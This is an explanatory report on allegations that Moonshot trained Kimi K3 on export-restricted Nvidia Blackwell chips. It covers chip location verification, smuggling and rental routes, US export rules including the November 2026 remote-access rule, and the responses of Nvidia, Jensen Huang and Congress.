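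Researchers are also working on ways to check a chip's location without relying on its owner's paperwork. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes the usual proposal, in which a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Measurements from servers in several places narrow down the location.

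The server also has to verify which chip replied. Otherwise a smuggler could move the real chip to another country and leave a decoy to answer in its place. Nvidia's chips have secret cryptographic keys that can identify them, but a smuggler who has the chip in a laboratory might be able to extract the keys.

Tee and Happel propose using tiny manufacturing differences between chips instead. Their program has a chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies between chips, even those of the same type. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs the program with many different seeds and stores the results. Later, the verifier sends the chip one of these seeds and checks the result and the time it took. Each seed is used only once, so the owner can't send back an old answer.

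This kind of fingerprint differs from DePue's, which can't identify an individual chip because every GB200 fills a table in the same way. He could reproduce K3's pattern on a rented GB200 for the same reason.

Tee and Happel tried their program on 24 H200s, running it ten times with each of two seeds on every chip. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and the other two as tests. They identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single test run, and every time when they took the better match of two. The result is promising, but the sample was very small, and a real system would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips. Tee and Happel have also not yet shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same after transport or changes in temperature.

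Timing is another difficulty, because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, much longer than a signal needs to travel. Moving a chip from Bangkok to Beijing, about 3,300 kilometres away, would delay its reply to a server in Bangkok by at least 22 milliseconds. An owner who made the program run 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds and could hide the move.

Even a perfected version of the location check could not establish where Moonshot's chips were in the first half of 2026. The verifier has to record each chip's fingerprint before the sale and then check its location regularly, so a check made now would not show where a chip was when Moonshot trained K3. The check also shows only a chip's location, so investigators would still need the data centre's records to find out who had used it.

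## How Moonshot could have reached the chips, and what the law said

Moonshot could have bought Blackwell chips outside China through a subsidiary or partner, used chips smuggled into China, or rented computing time in a foreign data centre. When it made K3, US law prohibited smuggling and generally allowed renting. A seller needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, but the US government had left this requirement somewhat unclear for about a year.

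US export rules apply to a chip wherever it is in the world. A company may need a licence to ship a chip out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it to a new user within a foreign country. Whoever ships or transfers the chip is responsible for getting the licence. The rules also forbid anyone to buy, finance or use a chip they know was supplied illegally. Moonshot could therefore be liable as a customer, but investigators would usually have to show that it knew the supply was illegal.

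### Buying chips outside China

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply the most advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the buyer is in Singapore or Thailand. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains how it became unclear whether this requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it to a different part of the regulations through the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the plan's new requirements. Because the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was now among the new ones, a seller could easily conclude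 that BIS had dropped it too.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* that Trump administration officials later worried that Chinese companies had taken advantage of this. She wrote that companies such as Alibaba could legally buy Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in most countries outside China.

BIS disagreed that they were legal. It wrote in its guidance of 31 May 2026 that sellers still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad, because the requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. A spokesperson told Tolomia (2026) that the guidance only clarified requirements "in place since 2023". Trade lawyers agreed that the 2023 requirement remained in force, but wrote in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that the rollback had created ambiguity.

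BIS seems to have the better legal argument, since announcing that you won't enforce a regulation does not repeal it. In January, it had also published a rule in the Federal Register (2026) that kept a presumption of denial for licences to Chinese-owned companies outside China, which would have made little sense if those companies needed no licence. Still, a seller could reasonably complain that the agency had misled it. Under the guidance, genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the rules did not have to stop using or servicing chips already in place "until further notice".

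GB300 servers began reaching customers in mid-2025, and the trace in K3 suggests that Moonshot had access to a GB200 or GB300 by mid-May 2026. If Moonshot started K3 on the servers that Kratsios said it had acquired, it acquired them during the year when the licence requirement was in doubt. The seller would still have needed a licence, but might have believed it didn't.

Kratsios's word "acquired" is the main evidence that Moonshot itself used this route. A partner could also have bought the chips. Alibaba rented some Nvidia capacity to Moonshot, and Stanciuc used Alibaba as her example of a company that could buy Blackwells abroad. An Alibaba subsidiary could have bought some and rented them to Moonshot, but neither fact shows that it did. The seller would have needed a licence for such a sale because Alibaba is Chinese, regardless of who rented the chips.

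### Smuggling chips into China

The law on smuggling was much clearer. Anyone sending a Blackwell chip to China needed a licence, and nobody has reported such a licence. The seller, a front company, a freight agent and the final buyer could all be liable if they knew what was happening. Many would be outside the United States and hard to prosecute, but the US government could still restrict their access to American technology.

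The Information's anonymous sources and the disputed Qingyang papers both connect Moonshot with Blackwell chips inside China. In both accounts another company owned the servers, so Moonshot is not the smuggler in either. Moonshot could still be liable for using the chips if it knew they had arrived illegally. A large AI company would struggle to argue that it had simply assumed there was a licence.

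Researchers have found more evidence about Chinese buyers in general. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. C4ADS also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

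These quantities are much smaller than what Moonshot needed. At Unemployment Labs' estimate of $70,000 per Blackwell chip, $13.4 million would buy about 190, while K3 probably needed 2,000 to 3,000. C4ADS believes its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips named in the documents and looked at government records from a short period. That is very likely right, since smugglers have a reason not to name the chip on a customs form, and a private company like Moonshot doesn't have to publish its purchases as a public university might.

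The third supply path C4ADS describes is companies with hidden owners. Its example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US scrutiny that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. That figure is not an estimate of how much hardware reached China.

### The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), published by the chip research company SemiAnalysis, gives a far larger estimate, that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity. If each Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips. A cluster of 3,000 for K3 would be 0.4% of that total.

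The public part of their argument rests on trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they were shipped. A server made in Taiwan and sent to China through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

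This suggests that many servers take an indirect route, but the ratio of 75 is a poor measure of how many, since it could be very large simply because Taiwan sends few servers to China directly. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence, as Nanos and colleagues acknowledge.

They therefore look at prices. The servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia have an average value of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. The average rose sharply in 2026 and is now higher than for servers Taiwan sends to the United States. This is good evidence that many of the servers coming through Indonesia and Malaysia contain AI chips, but it can't show which chips. A server with eight H200s can also cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the US government licensed some H200 sales to China in 2026. The statistics don't separate licensed shipments from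 smuggled ones.

In public statistics, Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $70,000 per chip, that would buy about 157,000 Blackwells, or 0.3 gigawatts, and not all of the $11 billion was for goods imported directly into China. The rest of the 1.5 gigawatts must come from earlier years or from data that the public can't see. For instance, Nanos and colleagues believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but they offer the details only to subscribers. SemiAnalysis sells the databases behind its estimates, so it benefits when readers believe that its private data reveal a large hidden trade. That doesn't discredit the estimate, but outsiders can check only part of it.

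SemiAnalysis's $11 billion figure is more than 700 times the value of the purchases and shipments that C4ADS documented. The figures differ partly because C4ADS counted only cases where it found the chip's name in a record, while SemiAnalysis made inferences from a whole category of trade. The real quantity is probably far above C4ADS's count, but nobody has shown publicly that it reaches 1.5 gigawatts. Even a much smaller trade could have supplied K3. The studies show that smuggling on the necessary scale was feasible, but they don't show that Moonshot benefited from it, because neither connects a shipment with the company.

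### Renting chips in another country

A company that rents a chip in a foreign data centre sends it data and instructions and receives the results, while the chip stays where it is. BIS decided in a January 2009 advisory opinion that supplying computing power this way was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of companies letting foreigners use a program on an American server, as long as the users couldn't download it or otherwise obtain the code.

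This distinction makes some sense. A company that owns a chip can resell it, take it apart or put it to military use, and the US government can't easily get it back, whereas a data center owner can cut off a customer who rents chips at any time. But the distinction works badly for AI training, because the valuable product is the finished model, which the customer can download. Moonshot could have trained K3 in Thailand, downloaded a few terabytes of weights and never needed the chips again.

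Many Chinese companies used this freedom. Kok and colleagues reported an estimate by Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research, that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected the amount to grow from the equivalent of about one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, assuming no new restrictions.

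The evidence that Moonshot pursued this route is fairly strong, but most of it dates from after K3. Kratsios and Bloomberg's sources both described Moonshot using Nvidia chips in Thailand. In early November, Hess (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* that the company was looking for Nvidia chips at European neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Moonshot mainly wanted capacity for running its models but also asked about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Its abandoned deal in Indonesia was for $150 million worth of access to Blackwell chips.

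### Whether the alleged conduct broke the rules

Whether Moonshot's use of the chips breached US export rules, as Stan reported, depends mainly on how it got them:

| What may have happened | Did anyone need a licence when Moonshot made K3? | Who would be liable? | Evidence about Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot bought GB300 servers abroad | Yes, though sellers had some excuse for doubt | The seller; Moonshot if it knew | Kratsios's word "acquired" |
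| Moonshot used Blackwell servers inside China | Yes, whoever sent them there | The suppliers; Moonshot if it knew | Anonymous sources; the disputed Qingyang papers |
| Moonshot rented from a non-Chinese company abroad | Generally no | Generally nobody | Kratsios's word "accessed"; later approaches to foreign data centres |
| Moonshot rented from a Chinese company abroad | Not for the rental, but for supplying that company with the chips | The seller and perhaps the landlord | Bloomberg's account of Alibaba |

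The official claim about Thailand therefore doesn't describe a breach by itself. Before November 2026, a Thai company could generally buy GB300s without a US licence and rent them to Moonshot. Li (2026), in *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1*, summarised the allegation as training on restricted chips "accessed outside China". If that were the whole allegation, Moonshot might have done nothing illegal. The claim about acquired servers is more serious, because a seller needed a licence to supply Moonshot with a GB300 anywhere outside the United States.

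The freedom to rent had exceptions. In May 2025, BIS warned that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Kratsios did not accuse Moonshot of training models for either purpose in the sentences that reporters quoted.

The case is harder if a data centre bought its chips specifically to serve Moonshot. BIS wrote in its May guidance that sellers needed a licence when chips were "for" Chinese-owned companies. An official could argue that racks bought to fill a Moonshot contract were for Moonshot, even if a Thai company owned them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes BIS's assertions about earlier data centres with Chinese remote customers as "significant but contestable".

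The broad reading of "for" is hard to reconcile with the opinions of 2009 and 2014. Politicians who supported new restrictions also spoke as if the old ones had left a gap. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, praised BIS for closing "loopholes China has been exploiting for years", and a loophole is normally something the rules allow.

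### The rule of November 2026

The government spent months working on a rule about remote access. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* described a small group of officials drafting it, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* later reported that it was nearly ready. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule in mid-November, a few days after DePue published his study. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule was meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments.

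The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies have to follow it while BIS collects comments for 60 days. It makes three changes relevant to Moonshot's routes to the chips.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the US that provides a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese-owned company. Under US export law, a supplier counts as knowing something if it is aware that it is very likely. If the data centre takes on such a customer later, its owner or operator has to get the licence. BIS will decide applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, because it does not regard them as the same threat to national security.

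Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to five more countries where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned companies there are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. Suppliers previously had to consider generally who owned the buyer, but they now need a licence even to supply a Thai company with no known connection to China.

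BIS restates the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad in the rule without changing it. BIS also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. This should end the confusion that began in May 2025, because the requirement no longer depends on a regulation the government has said it won't enforce.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for a "significant" amount of computing power as 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on, using the format that gives the highest result. A GB200 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 40,000. The threshold therefore works out at roughly:

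| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | 16,000 | 750 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

The rule adds together the computing power of data centres that share work over a network as one system, so an operator can't stay below the limit just by splitting a large cluster among several buildings. It also applies to American chips built into foreign-made servers.

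Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule have 90 days to get a licence, until 17 February 2027. If they carry on without one, they "face future export restrictions", which would make it hard for them to buy more chips.

### What the rule would have meant for K3

The new rule would very probably have covered the use of GB300s in Thailand if Moonshot trained K3 there. At 60,000 TPP each, 2,000 GB300s total 120 million TPP, ten times the threshold. If Moonshot instead used 20,000 H200s, as people close to the company told Bloomberg, the rule would still have applied, because those chips total 320 million TPP. The need for a licence would therefore not have depended on whether the chips in Thailand were Hopper or Blackwell.

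But Kratsios didn't say how many chips Moonshot had used in Thailand. A single rack of 72 GB300s comes to only 4.3 million TPP, so Moonshot could still rent one without triggering the remote-access requirement, as long as the data centre had no other large Chinese customers. The rack's supplier would now need a licence to send it to Thailand, unless an American company would own it.

The rule would have changed little for the servers that Moonshot allegedly acquired, because the seller already needed a licence. But it might have made them harder to get in secret. Before November, a front company in Thailand could have ordered the servers by hiding its link to Moonshot. Now it would also have to apply for a licence, which gives officials a chance to ask who the real customer is.

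The November rule does not make Moonshot's earlier conduct illegal. The company finished K3 in July, four months before the rule took effect, so investigators would have to judge that work by the older rules. If Moonshot was still renting a large cluster in November, the data centre has to apply for a licence to continue. The rule puts the duty mainly on suppliers and data centres rather than Moonshot because the US government has much more influence over companies that want to keep buying Nvidia chips.

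Moonshot abandoned the Indonesian deal in the week the US announced the rule, according to two people who spoke to The Information. Other Chinese companies expected trouble from the rule. Tencent warned that its next model might take longer to develop, and bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, as Kok and colleagues reported. An analyst they interviewed thought start-ups like Moonshot were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from their Chinese rivals instead.

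Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The chips in them never leave the country, so they are not exported. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the government's export-control powers to remote access. BIS could then regulate chip rentals directly, even when no chip is shipped or transferred. Another bill, the MATCH Act, deals with the equipment that China needs to make its own chips.

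## How the companies, Nvidia and US officials responded

As of early December 2026, none of the four Chinese companies appears to have responded publicly to DePue's report, and no US official appears to have cited it. Kratsios's July claim received more replies, but few of them were about chips.

| Who | Reply to the official claim (July) | Reply to the report (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | No comment; an employee mocked the distillation claim | None known |
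| DeepSeek, MiniMax, Ant Group | The claim was not about them | None known |
| Chinese government | Rejected it | None known |
| Nvidia | No comment; Huang opposed a ban on Chinese AI | None known |
| Kratsios | (He made the claim) | None known |
| Commerce Department | Said it was still investigating | None known |

Nvidia's general position on smuggling changed. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he believed smuggling was going on, a year after the company had dismissed a report of it. But he said this during an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore company, not in reply to DePue.

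### The Chinese companies and their government

DeepSeek was the first of the four to face such an allegation. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had used thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips to build its new model. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network.

Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post either, as *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* noted the next day. Randy Xian, the employee who joked about training a frontier model in 15 days, was responding to the distillation charge, and the post that Shen quoted doesn't mention chips. Anonymous people close to Moonshot did address the chips, but not on the record, telling Bloomberg that the company had trained K3 on H200s. Moonshot could benefit from their account without having to defend it. Kratsios could also still be right that Moonshot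 had some GB300s, if the company used them for something else.

Alibaba's denial that it had supplied H200s made that account harder to believe. The Next Web reported that Alibaba did not deny the deal itself, and that the cluster was a substantial part of Moonshot's total computing power. Alibaba could have named the chips if it wanted to clear Moonshot.

The Chinese government rejected the American accusations within two days, saying that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). This was mainly a reply to the charge that Moonshot had taken Anthropic's technology, and it doesn't settle whether Moonshot had GB300s, since a company can develop its own methods on another company's chips.

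DePue's report gave the companies a more specific accusation to answer, and for MiniMax and Ant Group it was a new one. The four companies' silence is weak evidence that he is right. Moonshot, for one, could easily refute him if he had K3's seed wrong, and it has shown that it will dispute a story about chips by denying any part in the Qingyang financing.

But a company might stay silent even if DePue were wrong. Any statement about where K3 started could lead to questions about where Moonshot trained it and who supplied the chips, and an honest answer might expose a landlord or an investor to American penalties. The Chinese government is also pushing for self-reliance in chips, so a Chinese developer gains little at home by discussing its dependence on Nvidia, whichever generation of chip it used.

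### Nvidia from December 2025 to July 2026

In a story on DeepSeek, The Information described an elaborate scheme in which people set up phantom data centres abroad, took the Blackwell chips apart and carried them into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", but that it would investigate any credible tip (Alleyne, 2025, *Nvidia Denies ‘Far-Fetched’ Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China’s DeepSeek*). Doubting this scheme is not the same as denying that anyone ever smuggled its chips.

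A flat denial would have been hard to sustain anyway. Alleyne noted that US prosecutors had just exposed a smuggling operation involving more than $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Nvidia was also reportedly introducing technology to verify its chips' locations. The smuggled chips were Hoppers, however, and nobody had yet shown publicly that Blackwells were reaching China in quantity.

DePue's findings address only part of Nvidia's remark. The Blackwell layouts in DeepSeek's V4 models suggest that The Information was right that DeepSeek used Blackwells, but the layouts would look the same if DeepSeek had rented the chips in another country. The claims about phantom data centres and dismantling still rely on anonymous sources.

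In July, Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on Kratsios's post. Stan's article described a disagreement over policy. Huang thought the answer was to embrace Chinese AI, not ban it, a view consistent with accepting everything Kratsios wrote about GB300s. The article's summary said that "Nvidia's boss disagrees", which could give the impression that Huang had disputed the facts.

Huang had a commercial interest in the argument. He had pressed the US government to allow more sales to China and warned that export controls were encouraging Chinese companies to develop rival chips. Evidence of smuggling could help him by persuading officials that the controls don't work, or hurt him by leading them to tighten the controls and watch Nvidia's customers more closely. By late 2026 officials were doing the latter.

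### The Megaspeed inquiry and Huang's brief departure

US investigators suspect Megaspeed, a data-centre operator, of routing Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Unnamed officials told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. The investigators declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". In a joint statement on 17 November 2026, the two departments promised to prosecute any criminal conduct by Megaspeed but announced no charges.

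The inquiry became a crisis for Nvidia in November, when Huang acknowledged a relationship with a Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang left Nvidia in mid-November, the same week that DePue published, and was back by 23 November, when AFP's *AI and spies* (2026) described him as newly reinstated. President Trump reportedly assured Nvidia's leaders that his administration had found no national security risk, although investigations were still under way. Huang has denied wrongdoing.

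The affair is relevant to Moonshot because it brought Huang before Congress to answer questions about smuggling, but it does not show where Moonshot got its chips. Kratsios did not name Megaspeed in the sentence about GB300s, and DePue's method can't identify a supplier.

### What Huang conceded

On 1 December, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on the CCP questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of the transcript, in which Huang said he had seen reports of chip smuggling and "did not deny it". He also would not stand by earlier statements that nobody had diverted chips to China.

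This was a cautious reversal. The quoted words are in the third person, so they are evidently a summary of his testimony and not his own sentence. Declining to deny a report is also weaker than confirming it. The House panel presented the result more boldly, under the words "Jensen Finally Admits AI Chip Diversion Exists". Tangermann went further and wrote that Huang had admitted that Nvidia itself smuggled chips into China, but nothing in the words he quotes supports that. Huang's defence was that Nvidia didn't know, according to Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*.

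Two days later, Huang was more direct at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, telling its chairman, Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) called this the first time he had acknowledged that people had smuggled the company's advanced chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was working to strengthen its safeguards.

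The sentence concedes less than some of the headlines suggest:

- He gave it as his belief, and did not say what evidence had convinced him.
- He spoke of smuggling in the present tense, so he was not only describing old cases.
- He referred to "our chips" and not to Blackwells, so the sentence would be true if all the smuggled chips were Hoppers.
- He named no buyer, country or quantity. Reporters took him to mean China, which was the subject of the hearing.
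- He did not say that Nvidia had sold the computers to the smugglers or had known about them.

Huang admitted the smuggling but still claimed that Nvidia had followed the rules. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia's chips often pass through a server maker and then a distributor or data-centre company before anyone switches them on. If a later owner sends a server to China without a licence, that owner has broken the law, but Nvidia may not have.

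Whether that defence holds depends on what Nvidia knew. Avoiding the question would not protect the company, because being aware that something is very likely counts as knowing it. Gioino reports that a Republican senator demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what officials had told Nvidia, and that members of both parties wanted evidence that the government had contacted the company about Megaspeed. If the letters contain a clear warning and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed afterwards, Huang will find it much harder to say that the company didn't know.

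Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, used her opening statement to accuse Huang of repeatedly lying to the public and investors to justify his chip sales to China. Bell (2026), in *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, quotes him telling the hearing, "I made statements that were truthful." That seems to conflict with his refusal on 1 December to stand by his old denials, unless he was referring to other statements or meant that he had believed the denials when he made them.

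Huang's testimony adds very little to the evidence about Moonshot. Prosecutors had already shown that people smuggled Nvidia chips, and outside estimates of the trade are large. Сизов cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes meant to hide their destination. But Nvidia's chief executive no longer disputes that the trade exists, so no one can use his earlier denials to rebut officials who allege smuggling.

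Huang's statement about smuggled computers also doesn't cover rented chips, which may be what Kratsios meant by "accessed". Stephen Wu, the investor, told reporters before the November rule that Nvidia's chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in".

### Whether officials used the report

Kratsios doesn't appear to have mentioned DePue's findings, although they supported his claim that Moonshot had used Blackwell chips and came from outside the government. Unemployment Labs had referred to the earlier allegations by US officials. TechCrunch's article, in the version by Сизов, cited Kratsios's July statement alongside DePue's results and presented the Chinese companies' apparent access to Blackwells as a sign of the scale of Nvidia's problem.

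His silence may mean little. He might have considered the matter closed, or not wanted to rely on a method that leaves out Thailand, the purchase of the servers and distillation. If the government has its own evidence, it may also prefer not to have it compared with someone else's.

The Commerce Department has not publicly said whether its investigation into Chinese access to chips considered the report. The department could test DePue's central result without secret information by repeating his comparison on K3's published weights. Its public statements in November were mostly about Megaspeed. A spokesperson said the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules". Speaking about Megaspeed on 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "Commerce has the pen", apparently meaning that it was up to the Commerce Department to act.

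#### The November measures

BIS released its rule on remote access to chips a few days after DePue published his report, but the report probably didn't prompt the rule. The Information had described officials drafting the rule well before the report came out, and they could hardly have written something so detailed within a week. The report also could not have helped BIS choose the five countries that the rule singles out, because a model's weights don't show where a chip was.

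The Megaspeed affair is more likely to have affected the timing. Three House committee chairmen had written to Huang about national security on 4 November, and by mid-November the president and the Treasury secretary were answering questions about the case. Nanos and colleagues describe the new measures as policy changes made since Nvidia ousted Huang, which establishes when the government acted but not why. The long drafting history suggests that officials wanted such a rule anyway, and that the affair at most made it easier or more urgent to publish. No official appears to have credited the rule to DePue.

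#### Congress

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the CCP published a joint report on Chinese AI models on 20 November, eight days after DePue's. Neither the chairmen's foreword nor the headings of the five findings mention his work or restricted chips, although the report covers the same kind of open-weight models. The most closely related finding attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, with American companies helping to supply the training data.

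The committees had been working since April, mainly on a different question, how far American businesses had come to depend on Chinese models. They requested documents from companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. The two publications came out so close together that the omission is not a judgment on DePue's method.

DePue's method might help with one of the chairmen's concerns, that a developer can download a model, adapt it and rename it without disclosing its origin. K2.5 kept K2's Hopper trace through about 15 trillion tokens of further training, so a renamed model built on K3 should keep K3's trace too. An investigator could check for it quickly because DePue has already found K3's seed and layout. A match would show that the model descended from K3 or from another model started with the same seed on the same type of chip. The check wouldn't work for a new model trained from scratch on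 K3's outputs, because that model would have its own starting values.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Scott came closer to the official claim. In his opening statement, he spoke of reports that Chinese developers were "remotely accessing advanced American chips in places like Singapore, Malaysia, and Thailand" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He did not name Moonshot, Kratsios or DePue. The reference to Thailand can't have come from DePue's findings, but it fits both Kratsios's post and Bloomberg's account of the cluster that Alibaba supplied.

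Scott listed remote access, smuggling and the use of intermediaries as ways to "evade or outright violate" the export controls. That wording doesn't specify which of these were illegal, and renting remote access usually wasn't before November. He called all of it unacceptable, but that is a position on what the law should be and doesn't help establish whether Moonshot broke the law in force when it made K3.

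Both parties intend to keep pursuing the issue. Scott told Huang he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, and Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, called for subpoenas for Nvidia board members. Mollman and Feldman report that the committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, to be used if he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December. In July, an agency in Lutnick's department was investigating Chinese companies' access to chips, so senators could ask him whether it has confirmed what Kratsios said about Moonshot.
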